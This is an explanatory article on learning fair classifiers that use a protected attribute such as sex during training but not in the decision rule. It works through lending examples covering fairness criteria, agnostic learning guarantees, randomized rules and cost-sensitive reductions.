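# Learning fair classifiers that use protected attributes in training but not in prediction

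## What the learner knows in training and what the rule knows when it decides

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that studies how to learn decision rules from data while keeping their results similar across groups of people, such as men and women. Most methods require data on each person's group. Some require it only during training and produce a rule that works without it.

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers. Each record contains the borrower's features, X, which are the information a decision may rest on, such as income, debts and years in the current job. It also contains a label, Y, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. Finally, it contains the borrower's sex, which in this example is the protected attribute, A, a characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. The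 lender wants to use these records to produce a classifier, a rule that takes an applicant's features and returns "approve" or "refuse". The rule must not take sex as an input.

The lender leaves sex out of the rule's inputs so that two applicants with the same features get the same answer whatever their sex. This is the usual way to avoid disparate treatment (the US legal term for intentional different treatment), and it means new applicants need not disclose their sex. The lender uses sex in training to detect and limit a gap in approvals between men and women, which a neutral-looking rule can still produce. A separate legal doctrine, disparate impact, covers such gaps.

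### Error rates and three fairness criteria

Suppose the archive covers 100 men, 60 of whom repaid, and 100 women, 40 of whom repaid. The lender tries a candidate rule on these records.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who repaid | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 |
| Approved among those who defaulted | 12 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Approved in all | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

The error rate is the share of people for whom the rule's answer differs from the label. The rule refuses 12 men and 16 women who repaid and approves 12 men and 12 women who defaulted, so it errs on 52 of 200 people, or 26%. The true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the rule approves, is 80% for men and 60% for women. The false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom it approves, is 30% for men and 20% for women.

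Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The candidate rule approves 60% of men and 36% of women, so it misses parity by 24 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. A rule that approved 32 of the 40 women who repaid, instead of 24, would satisfy it, with a rate of 80% in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which would still be 30% for men and 20% for women. Refusing four more of the men who defaulted would make these rates equal too. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed both criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the formal definition of equalized odds, which is that the prediction and the protected attribute are independent conditional on the outcome.

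The improved rule satisfies equalized odds but still approves 56 men and 44 women. Equalized odds and demographic parity conflict in this way whenever the groups repay at different rates. A perfect rule would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who repaid, which would satisfy equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 20 points. *FairReweighing* (2025) criticizes demographic parity for ruling out a perfect predictor when outcomes differ between groups.

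The strength of that objection depends on the labels. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, consider equal outcomes well suited to cases where the labels are past decisions that may have been biased, such as an employer's record of whom it hired. They warn that the same criterion can mislead when the labels show which decision was actually right. Loan repayment looks more like the second kind of label, although a lender observes it only for people it lent to.

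The learner usually works with a group fairness constraint, a limit on how far such a rate may differ between groups, rather than exact equality. Zafar and colleagues express this limit as a ratio. Under the "80% rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports, one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other's. The ratio for the lender's first rule is only 36/60, or 60%.

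### The learning algorithm and the rule it returns

Two different objects are at work here. The learning algorithm takes in the whole archive and returns a rule. The rule takes in one person and returns a decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, write the two as separate mappings. With *n* records in the archive, ordinary learning has the form

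$$(\mathcal X\times\mathcal Y)^n \to (\mathcal X\to\mathcal Y),$$

and learning with the protected attribute in training only has the form

$$(\mathcal X\times\mathcal Y\times\mathcal A)^n \to (\mathcal X\to\mathcal Y).$$

The bracket on the right is the rule, and it is the same kind of object in both lines. The lines differ only in the data used to choose it.

The statement "our model does not use sex" can therefore be true of the decision rule but false of the algorithm that learned it. Two lenders could both make this statement if one deleted the sex column before training and the other compared many candidate rules, none with sex as an input, and kept the most accurate one whose approval gap between men and women stayed under five points. Changing the recorded sex of a new applicant would not affect either lender's decision. But if the entries for sex were changed throughout the training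 data and both lenders retrained, the second might get a different rule, while the first would get the same one as before.

Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018), in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, make the same distinction with a loan example in which the approval decision may not depend on sex, but the choice of the approval rule may take demographic differences into account. Their permitted classifiers *c* must satisfy *c*(−1, *x*) = *c*(1, *x*), where the first input is race, coded as −1 or 1, and *x* is everything else about a person. A rule that meets this condition is attribute-blind, and one that takes the attribute as an input is attribute-aware.

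Published papers define "unawareness" differently. *FairReweighing* uses the term for keeping the attribute out of training. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that does not explicitly rely on protected attributes in its predictions or decisions. The second lender meets the definition based on predictions but not the one based on training.

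### Four cases of access to the attribute

Since an organisation may have the attribute at either stage, at both or at neither, there are four cases.

| Attribute available | Example | Fairness methods that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| In training and in prediction | A hospital records patients' sex and feeds it into a risk score | All group methods, including a separate cut-off or a separate classifier for each group |
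| In training only | A lender has sex in its archive but must keep it out of approvals | Constraints or penalties during training; relabelling or reweighting the archive; audits on archived data |
| In prediction only | An employer buys a screening score built from files without sex, and asks for sex on its own application form | Separate cut-offs that equalize acceptance rates among current applicants; equal opportunity and equalized odds only once outcomes by group accumulate |
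| In neither | A creditor may not collect applicants' race or sex | Guessing group membership from other data; protecting whichever group fares worst; treating similar people alike |

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) states that most methods assume developers observe the protected attribute throughout development and deployment. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, describes the usual requirement more loosely, as access to the attribute either at training time or in production.

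A decision-maker who can use the protected attribute in both training and prediction can set a separate cut-off for each group. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a rule that accepts people whose model scores are above their group's cut-off. Small shifts in the cut-offs change decisions only for borderline people, about whom the model is least certain, so the first reductions in the gap between the groups' acceptance rates lower accuracy only slightly.

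An attribute-blind rule cannot do this, because its inputs do not include the group membership that determines each person's cut-off. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) expresses the difference through the probability that a person with given features belongs to a given group. This probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a blind rule, but is always exactly 0 or 1 for an aware rule.

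Having access to the protected attribute only at prediction is probably the rarest case, and it tends not to last, because an organisation that asks every applicant for the attribute soon has past records that include it.

Often, protected attributes are available neither in training nor at prediction. Wang and colleagues point to legal limits on collection and to people's reluctance to disclose; only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, for example. They also review methods that work without these attributes, each of which has a weakness. A method that protects the worst-served group without knowing who belongs to it may instead protect a collection of people whom the model happened to misclassify. A method that treats similar people alike requires somebody to choose a measure of similarity.

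Guessing the attribute is the most natural substitute for knowing it, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a rule is fair for the guessed attribute and unfair for the true one. Suppose one district has 40 women among 100 applicants and another has 10 among 100, and a lender assigns each applicant the likelier sex for the district. All 200 people are then labeled as men, so the lender finds no gap between the sexes, whatever it decides. If it approves everyone in the second district and nobody in the first, it approves 10 of 50 women (20%) and 90 of 150 men (60%).

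### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the disparity

A lender that has the sex column could delete it before training, which would put it in the same position as the creditor who never collected it. The disparity usually remains, because other permitted features act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro call these "redundant encodings".

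Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, describe an earlier experiment in which Calders and Verwer used US census records to predict whether a person had a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women did, a gap of 0.19. A standard classifier that used sex as an input widened the gap in its predictions to about 0.34. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of classifiers to neglect infrequent patterns, since few women had high incomes. Removing sex from the training data reduced the gap in predictions to 0.28, which was still wider than the gap in the records.

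Without the column, the lender also can't measure the problem directly. Each of the three criteria compares a rate in one group with a rate in another, and computing either rate directly requires the attribute, so the lender has to turn to outside data.

In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give an example of redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. In their illustrative records, 25% of New Yorkers receive a bad credit rating, but 95% of people in one neighbourhood do. The records do not contain race, but according to a census, 80% of that neighbourhood's residents are black. Out of every 100 residents, 5 did not receive a bad rating. Even if all 5 were black, 75 of the 80 black residents did receive one, so the rate among them is at least about 94%, some 3.7 times the rate for the city.

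The inference works because almost everybody in the neighbourhood got the same rating. If half of them had got it, the same arithmetic could only place the rate among black residents somewhere between 37.5% and 62.5%. The inference also assumes that the people in the lender's records resemble the residents in the census.

The lender might also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders include a baseline method that drops the protected attribute and the features most correlated with it. But a feature such as income may both correlate with sex and predict repayment, so deleting it would discard information that the lender legitimately wants. The lender would also need data on sex to find out which features to drop.

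### From discrimination-aware data mining to "disparate learning processes"

Computer scientists took up the problem in 2008, when *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini) showed that removing all discriminatory attributes does not guarantee freedom from discrimination when other background knowledge is available. Lipton and colleagues regard it as the earliest approach to use the protected attribute only in training, since it used the attribute to narrow down the acceptable rules of an expert system. Economists were working on a similar question, and *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects that preserves predictive accuracy better than banning contentious variables such as postcodes outright.

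Kamiran and Calders explicitly restricted their methods to using the attribute "only during learning and not at prediction time". They gave two reasons. Knowing the attribute when making a decision may lead to reverse discrimination, for which the decision-maker may be legally accountable, and it is contradictory to consult the attribute when the aim is that decisions should not depend on it. Their method repairs the data before learning. In an example with ten job applicants, employers had accepted four of five men and two of five women. The method ranks applicants by their estimated chance of acceptance, then relabels the highest-ranked rejected woman as accepted and the lowest-ranked accepted man as rejected, so that each group has three of five accepted. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the relabeled data.

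Other researchers changed the learning step. Kamishima and colleagues added a regularizer to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes. This penalty term grows as the predictions reveal more about the protected attribute. Zafar and colleagues instead minimized prediction error under a constraint that keeps the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary below a chosen limit.

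Of these two methods, only the constraint clearly produces a blind rule. Lipton and colleagues list an earlier version of Kamishima's method among those that use the attribute only in training, but Zafar and colleagues mark it as failing to avoid disparate treatment. The 2012 paper supports Zafar's reading, because its model has a separate set of weights for each value of the protected attribute, and choosing the right set for a new person requires that person's value.

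Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley later gave these methods their common name, "disparate learning processes", in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared in its conference version in 2018. They coined the term while criticising such methods, and applied it to any method that trains with the protected attribute and outputs an attribute-blind rule. In 2018, Alabi and colleagues examined what a learner restricted to permitted classifiers can guarantee without assuming anything about how well any of them fits the data.

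## The learning problem: matching the best fair rule among those permitted

Alabi and colleagues state their guarantee as an extension of agnostic learning, a standard framework in which the algorithm must find a rule nearly as accurate as the best one in a stated family, even if no rule in that family is accurate. Under a group fairness constraint, the best rule is the most accurate of those in the family that meet the constraint.

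### Agnostic learning

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, chose the word "agnostic" because the designer of a learning algorithm may know nothing in advance about how the labels arise. Earlier theory relied on Leslie Valiant's PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which assumes that some function from a known family produces every label. For a lender, this assumption fails when two borrowers have identical features but one repays and the other defaults. Kearns and colleagues took most of their model from David Haussler, who had studied how many examples agnostic learning needs, and used it to study how much computation is needed.

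In the agnostic model, an unknown probability distribution μ generates pairs (*x*, *y*) of features and label. The error of a rule *c*, written err(*c*), is the probability that *c*(*x*) differs from *y* on a fresh pair. A learner *M* receives a sample *Z* of *n* independent pairs and returns the rule *M*(*Z*). It is an agnostic learner for a family of rules $\bar{\mathcal C}$ if, for every distribution μ and all positive ε and δ,

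$$\Pr\Big[\operatorname{err}(M(Z)) \le \min_{\bar c\in\bar{\mathcal C}} \operatorname{err}(\bar c)+\varepsilon\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

provided that *n* is at least a fixed polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The accuracy parameter ε is the most by which the learner's error may exceed that of the best rule in the family. The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that an unrepresentative sample pushes the error past that limit. Suppose the best rule errs on 27.5% of applicants, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Then for at least 95% of the samples the lender might draw, the learner returns a rule that errs on at most 28.5% of applicants.

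The definition allows any distribution μ, but it assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the people to whom the rule will be applied. A lender's records may not satisfy this, since they show repayment only for people who received loans.

### Groups in the data but not in the rule

Alabi and colleagues add *K* groups, which may overlap. Each group has a group oracle, a procedure that determines whether a training example belongs to the group. Often the oracle only has to read one column of the data. The protected attribute is therefore part of *x*, and the restriction is that the learner may return only permitted classifiers.

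In their example, a person's data consist of race, gender and *d* numerical features. Race is protected, but a decision may depend on gender. The condition on permitted classifiers, *c*(−1, *x*) = *c*(1, *x*), therefore applies only to race, and *x* includes gender. Race is needed only for training, while gender is needed for both training and decisions.

The rules to be matched in this example are linear. They approve an applicant if a weighted sum of the features, θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …, is greater than zero. Switching the race entry from −1 to 1 changes the sum by 2θ₁, so fixing the race weight θ₁ at zero ensures that race never affects a decision. The learner can still use the race column to choose the other weights. For instance, it might put less weight on existing debts if that narrowed the approval gap between races.

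The learner can measure each such gap from two rates per group. For group *k*, FPR*ₖ* is the false positive rate, and FNR*ₖ* is the false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the rule refuses. Let $p_k^0$ and $p_k^1$ be the shares of the whole population who belong to group *k* and default or repay, and let $p_k$ be their sum. The approval rate in group *k* is then

$$\frac{p_k^0\,\mathrm{FPR}_k+p_k^1\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}_k)}{p_k}.$$

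Error rates can be computed from the same quantities. Alabi and colleagues can therefore state their result for any objective that is a function of these rates, as long as small changes in the rates cause only proportionately small changes in the objective. Groups can also be combinations of attributes, as in their example, where race, gender and label together give eight groups.

Suppose the objective is overall error, and the constraint is that the gap in approval rates may not exceed γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a permitted rule *c* for which

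$$\operatorname{err}(c)\ \le \min_{\bar c\in\bar{\mathcal C}:\ \operatorname{gap}(\bar c)\le\gamma}\operatorname{err}(\bar c)+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{gap}(c)\le\gamma+\varepsilon.$$

The guarantee allows a tolerance on the gap as well, because we can only estimate from a finite sample whether a rule meets the limit. It also requires at least one rule in $\bar{\mathcal C}$ to meet the limit. A rule that approves everyone always meets it, because it leaves no gap in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

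### What the learner may return and what it must match

The guarantee involves two families of rules. The permitted family $\mathcal C$ contains every rule the learner may return, and the comparison class $\bar{\mathcal C}$, which lies inside it, contains the rules whose performance the learner must nearly match. Kearns and colleagues called these the "hypothesis class" and the "touchstone class". Learning is proper if the two families are the same, and improper if the learner may also return rules from outside the comparison class. In the race and gender example, the comparison class contains only linear rules with a race weight of zero, but the permitted family contains every rule that ignores race, so the learner could return a decision tree or a neural network if it did nearly as well as the best of those linear rules.

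This freedom can make learning easier. A lender might use the rule "approve anyone who has a steady job and low debts, or who owns a home and has never defaulted". The same rule can be written as four requirements, all of which an applicant must meet: a steady job or a home, a steady job or no defaults, low debts or a home, and low debts or no defaults. Lists of requirements like these can express more rules than the original form can. Kearns and colleagues point out that, in the PAC model, a learner can efficiently learn rules of the original form if it may answer with such a list.

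The ban on using the protected attribute has to apply to every rule in the permitted family. If it applied only to the comparison class, an improper learner could return a rule that used race. The comparison class also has to stay inside the permitted family. If it included rules that used race, the best of them might be more accurate than any permitted rule, and no learner could guarantee to match it with a permitted rule.

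The guarantee is only as good as the comparison class. In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) warn that, in a related setting, a decision-maker who wants to discriminate could choose a comparison class in which every rule serves a particular group badly. The learner could then match the best of these rules and still serve that group badly.

### A population of 200 applicants

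A small example shows which rule the learner has to match. A lender has 100 applicants in group a and 100 in group b, and the only permitted feature is credit history, which is either good or poor.

| | Good history | Poor history |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 70 applicants, of whom 56 repay | 30 applicants, of whom 9 repay |
| Group b | 40 applicants, of whom 32 repay | 60 applicants, of whom 24 repay |

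Suppose these 200 people are the whole population, so there is no sampling error. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer for the same features, and only four such rules are possible here.

| Rule | Approved in a | Approved in b | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve good histories only | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 27.5% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 39.5% |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 60.5% |
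| Approve poor histories only | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 72.5% |

Approving only people with good histories is the most accurate rule. It approves 22 people who default and refuses 33 who would repay, for a total of 55 errors among 200 people. It approves 70% of group a and 40% of group b.

Now suppose the lender caps the gap at 10 points. Only two permitted rules meet the cap, approving everyone and refusing everyone, and approving everyone makes fewer errors, with 79. No rule that uses only credit history can meet the cap and have an error rate within a point of 27.5%, so a learner couldn't find one however much data it had. The learner must therefore match the best fair permitted rule, not the most accurate rule.

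### Why the theory allows randomized rules

The lender can get its error rate below 39.5% if it may decide some cases at random. Suppose it approves every applicant with a good history and approves each applicant with a poor history with probability two-thirds. On average it then approves 20 of the 30 applicants with poor histories in group a and 40 of the 60 in group b. The approval rates are 90% and 80%, so the gap is exactly 10 points. The rule wrongly approves 22 people with good histories and, on average, 38 with poor histories, and it refuses 11 who would have repaid. The total is 71 errors, an error rate of 35.5%.

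No other rule based on credit history does better under this cap. If a rule approves good histories with probability *p* and poor histories with probability *q*, its expected number of errors is 121 − 66*p* + 24*q*, and the gap is 30(*p* − *q*) points when *p* ≥ *q*. The cap therefore allows *p* to exceed *q* by at most one third. Raising both probabilities by the same amount reduces errors without changing the gap, so the best rule has *p* = 1 and *q* = 2/3, the smallest *q* the cap allows.

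Each point of gap that the lender tolerates lowers the best error by 0.4 points, from 39.5% with no gap to 27.5% with a gap of 30 points. Errors between these two require a randomized rule, because the best deterministic rule has an error of 39.5% whenever the gap is capped below 30 points.

The same rate of exchange between error and gap matters if the lender replaces the cap with a penalty. Alabi and colleagues enforce constraints by adding to the objective a multiple of the amount by which a rule exceeds the limit. In this population, if the penalty were 0.3 points of error for each excess point of gap, the best rule would have the full 30-point gap, because each excess point reduces error by more than 0.3 points. With a penalty of 0.5 points, the best rule would be the one with the 10-point gap.

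The lottery is also a mixture of two deterministic rules. The lender applies "approve good histories only" with probability one third and "approve everyone" with probability two thirds. The mixture's gap and error are weighted averages of the two rules' gaps and errors. Alabi and colleagues assume that both of their families are closed under randomization, meaning that each contains every such mixture of its members. The benchmark for the 200 applicants is therefore 35.5%, and a learner that returned "approve everyone" would miss it by four points.

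Without a constraint, mixtures don't help, because an average of error rates can't be lower than the lowest rate in it. Under a constraint they can, because a mixture may respect a limit that one of its parts breaks. Alabi and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a single facility must be placed in a network of two locations. Whichever location gets it, the other is worse off, and only a random choice treats them equally in expectation.

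Randomization can also help rules that take the protected attribute as an input. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) describes a population in which all members of an advantaged group have the same features, and three quarters of them succeed. In a disadvantaged group of equal size, half the members share those features and half of these succeed, while the other half have different features and never succeed. A deterministic rule must accept all of the advantaged group or none of it, so under exact demographic parity it must accept everyone or no one. Either way, it errs on half the population. The best randomized rule accepts half of the advantaged group at random and everyone in the disadvantaged group who has the shared features, and it errs on only three eighths of the population.

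In both examples, a lottery helps because the features are coarse, so a deterministic rule must accept or refuse large blocks of people together. When a rule uses a score with many distinct values, a fixed cut-off can usually come close to the required approval rates, so a lottery helps less.

### What a refused applicant could object to

On average, the lottery refuses 30 applicants with poor histories, 11 of whom would have repaid. It approves 60 others with the same recorded features, 38 of whom will default. A refused applicant can fairly complain that nothing about them explains the difference.

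*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) calls this objection individual unfairness, since the people who lose out may just be unlucky rather than the ones the classifier is least certain about. It also objects that randomizing can be wasteful, because the classifier may ignore information it already has. This second objection has little force against this lender, because its rule has no further information about applicants with poor histories, whose repayment is harder to predict than that of applicants with good histories.

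The seriousness of the individual's complaint depends on what the lender would have done otherwise. If it would have approved only applicants with good histories, the lottery makes no applicant worse off, and it raises the chance of approval for everyone with a poor history from zero to two thirds. If it would have approved everyone, the lottery denies 30 people loans to avoid 19 defaults.

Lotteries also cause a practical problem because the same person may get inconsistent decisions if the rule judges them repeatedly, as Agarwal and Deshpande note. An applicant with a poor history who applied three times, with a fresh draw each time, would have a 26 in 27 chance of at least one approval. If everyone did this, the lender would approve nearly everyone, and its error would rise towards 39.5%.

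Some organisations therefore want a deterministic rule even if it is less accurate. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) allows for this, accepting that such a rule may lose accuracy or mildly violate the constraint. With features as coarse as the lender's, however, a deterministic rule either adds four points of error or leaves a gap three times the cap.

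*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a deterministic rule can imitate a randomized one. A lender could, for example, replace the random draw with a fixed calculation on the application number. The decision would then be repeatable, so people could not improve their chances by asking for a second draw on the same application, but it would be just as arbitrary. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that the 2019 method typically gives similar people very different predictions, and looks for methods that treat them alike. Such methods cannot help when two applicants have the same value for the only permitted feature, because treating them alike means approving both or refusing both.

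### Low error in every group is a different goal

Multi-group agnostic learning has a similar name and also uses group data in training, but its goal is low error in every group, not similar approval rates. Rothblum and Yona require a single predictor whose loss in each group is not much larger than the lowest loss any member of the comparison class achieves in that group. The groups may overlap.

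The two goals conflict in the lender's population. Approving only applicants with good histories gives error rates of 23% in group a and 32% in group b, and no rule based on credit history does better in either group. This rule therefore meets the multi-group standard perfectly, but it leaves the 30-point approval gap in place. The randomized rule that reduces the gap to 10 points has error rates of 31% and 40%, eight points higher in each group.

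Rothblum and Yona warn that as the collection of groups grows, parity may be achievable only through trivial predictions or by deliberately predicting worse for some groups. Their standard avoids this problem, but it does not help someone concerned with access to loans. The randomized rule approves 80% of group b instead of 40%, but error rates alone do not reflect this gain in access.

Multi-group learning also allows the final rule to use the attribute. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) notes that the learned classifier will not in general belong to the comparison class, since each group may have a different best rule. If the groups do not overlap, the learner can apply each group's best rule to that group's members, but then it needs to know who belongs to which group when making each decision.

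### Separate classifiers need the attribute at the moment of decision

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea of one classifier per group. For each group, the method trains several classifiers that accept different numbers of people. It then picks one per group to minimize a joint loss, which can combine errors with a penalty for unequal acceptance rates.

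Dwork and colleagues illustrate the benefit of training a separate classifier for each group with a feature that predicts success in the majority group and failure in the minority group. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group membership is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Adding group membership as an input does not solve the problem, because a linear classifier must give the feature the same weight in both groups. No single linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate in both groups, whereas two separate classifiers are perfect. They call the largest possible loss from using one classifier instead of several the "cost of coupling", and prove that for linear classifiers and two groups it is at least 25 percentage points of error.

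In the lender's population, separate classifiers could approve some people with poor histories in group b and none in group a. This would narrow the gap with fewer errors, since 40% of people with poor histories repay in group b but only 30% in group a. An attribute-blind rule cannot do this. Dwork and colleagues themselves point out that using a different classifier for each demographic group is illegal in some jurisdictions for tasks such as hiring. Alabi and colleagues say their approach works whether or not the classifier has access to the attribute.

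### Privileged information serves accuracy

In learning using privileged information, as in this problem, the learner has extra data in training that the rule does not have at prediction. Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Vapnik and Vashist. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, compare the source of the extra data to a teacher who gives both the right answer to each example and an explanation.

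*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of developers who use biopsy results to train an image classifier that will later screen patients without a biopsy. It also describes the standard method, SVM+. An ordinary support vector machine looks for a boundary between two classes and allows each training example to violate it by some amount. During training only, SVM+ estimates that amount from the privileged data, such as the biopsy results, so that the learner can tell which examples are hard to classify.

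Here the extra data serves accuracy. It may help the learner find a good rule from fewer examples, but it doesn't change which rule is most accurate, because that depends only on the ordinary features and the labels. In the lender's population, the target would still be to approve only applicants with good histories, and the group column could at most help the learner find that rule sooner. Under a fairness constraint, the target depends on the group column, because without it nobody could tell that a 10-point cap rules out the 27.5% rule.

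Even the benefit to accuracy is uncertain. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) finds little theoretical basis for predicting when privileged information should improve a model. Bokov and colleagues distinguish how much the information could help a rule that still had it at prediction from how much of that benefit remains when the rule no longer has it. Quadrianto and Sharmanska connect the two fields in *Recycling Privileged Learning and Distribution Matching for Fairness* by adapting privileged learning to fairness constraints.

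### Without group data, the learner cannot evaluate the constraint

Fairness is harder to learn without demographic data because the learner has no group oracle even in training. If the lender's archive lacked the group column, it would show 110 applicants with good histories, of whom 88 repaid, and 90 with poor histories, of whom 33 repaid. The lender could still find the rule with 27.5% error, but it could not calculate that rule's approval gap. Even if it knew from a census that each group made up half of the applicants, group a might have anywhere from 10 to 100 of the good histories, so the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 90 points.

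*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses this kind of evidence, combining an organisation's own records with separate public data to find every joint distribution consistent with both. A public table of credit history by group would reduce the lender's range to a single figure if the table described the same population as the lender's applicants. According to the paper, guessing each person's group instead can introduce bias and raise legal concerns.

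## Algorithms that train with the attribute and return a rule without it

When the archive contains the group column, the lender still has to use it in training without making it an input to the rule. Usually, the training procedure uses each past borrower's group to calculate a penalty for a mistake about that borrower. It then gives these penalties and the permitted features to an ordinary learning algorithm, which looks for the rule with the lowest total penalty. Because that algorithm never receives the group column, the rule it returns cannot take the group as an input.

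### How group membership changes the cost of an error

Ordinary training assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong decision and 0 to every correct one. For the lender with 200 applicants, the most accurate rule approves 70% of group a and 40% of group b. The lender could add a fixed amount to the loss for approving anyone in group a and subtract the same amount from the loss for approving anyone in group b. If that amount is 0.6, approving someone in group a who defaults has a loss of 1.6, and approving someone in group b who repays has a loss of −0.6.

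Only the difference between the cost of approving and the cost of refusing affects the choice of rule. Each training example therefore reduces to a preferred decision and a weight.

| Past borrower | No surcharge | Surcharge of 0.6 | Surcharge of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, repaid | Approve, weight 1 | Approve, weight 0.4 | Refuse, weight 0.2 |
| Group a, defaulted | Refuse, weight 1 | Refuse, weight 1.6 | Refuse, weight 2.2 |
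| Group b, repaid | Approve, weight 1 | Approve, weight 1.6 | Approve, weight 2.2 |
| Group b, defaulted | Refuse, weight 1 | Refuse, weight 0.4 | Approve, weight 0.2 |

The learning algorithm has 90 people with poor credit histories and cannot tell their groups apart. Refusing them all makes 33 errors, because 33 of them repaid, and approving them all makes 57. A surcharge of 0.6 adds 18 for the 30 people in group a and subtracts 36 for the 60 in group b. This lowers the total for approval to 39, which is still higher than the 33 for refusal. With a surcharge of 1.2, the total for approval falls to 21, and the best rule approves them.

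The discounts outweigh the surcharges because poor histories are more common in group b. If poor histories were equally common in both groups, the discounts and surcharges would cancel out. This training method can shift approvals between groups only through features that carry information about the group.

A large surcharge also reverses some labels. At a surcharge of 1.2, a repaid loan in group a counts as a reason to refuse. This reversal applies to every repayer in group a, with a small weight, whereas the relabelling method of Kamiran and Calders reverses the labels of only a few borderline records.

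### The reductions approach

The lender still has to find the right surcharge. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a general procedure for finding it. The procedure reduces the problem to a series of cost-sensitive classification problems that existing software can solve.

Their procedure first writes the fairness requirement as linear inequalities in average decisions, such as the approval rate in a group or among its members who repay. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all fit this form. So does the 80% rule, since "group b's rate is at least 0.8 times group a's" is linear in the two rates. A requirement that approved applicants repay equally often in both groups does not fit, because it averages over approved applicants, and the rule itself determines who is approved.

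The next step moves the constraints into the objective. For a randomized rule *Q* and a cap of 10 points on the gap, the result is the Lagrangian

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\operatorname{err}(Q)+\lambda\,\big(\operatorname{gap}(Q)-0.10\big),$$

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of each unit of gap. For any fixed λ, minimizing *L* is a cost-sensitive problem of the kind in the table. Agarwal and colleagues derive the costs for demographic parity, with *C*⁰ as the cost of refusing a person and *C*¹ as the cost of approving:

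$$C^0=\mathbf 1\{Y\neq 0\},\qquad C^1=\mathbf 1\{Y\neq 1\}+\frac{\lambda_A}{p_A}-\sum_{a}\lambda_a.$$

Here $p_a$ is group *a*'s share of the training data, and $\lambda_a$ is positive for a group whose approval rate is too high and negative for one whose rate is too low. Dividing by $p_a$ makes the adjustment larger for small groups, because each decision changes their approval rate more. The lender's groups are equal in size and have multipliers λ and −λ, so the surcharge is 2λ.

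For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the label as well as the group. Under equal opportunity, only the costs for people who repaid would change. The lender's archive has 65 such people in group a and 56 in group b, so the cost of approving one would rise by about 3.1λ in group a and fall by about 3.6λ in group b.

With demographic parity, the cheapest rule for the lender depends on the multiplier as follows.

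| Multiplier λ | Cheapest rule | Gap (a minus b) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Approve good histories only | 30 points | 27.5% |
| Between 0.4 and 1.1 | Approve everyone | 0 | 39.5% |
| Above 1.1 | Approve poor histories only | −30 points | 72.5% |

The best rule first changes when the multiplier reaches 0.4, because each point of gap removed adds 0.4 points of error. Also refusing people with good histories removes another 30 points of gap but adds 33 points of error, so it is worthwhile only when the multiplier is above 1.1. The lender wants a rule with a 10-point gap, but no multiplier makes that rule the only best choice. At exactly 0.4, "approve good histories only" ties with "approve everyone" and with every mixture of the two.

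### Finding the mixture by a game

Agarwal and colleagues find the right mixture by treating the Lagrangian as a game between two players. One picks a rule to make *L* small, and the other picks multipliers, whose total may not exceed a bound *B*, to make *L* large. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice. If *B* is large enough, the first player's mixture of rules is then the most accurate one that meets the constraints.

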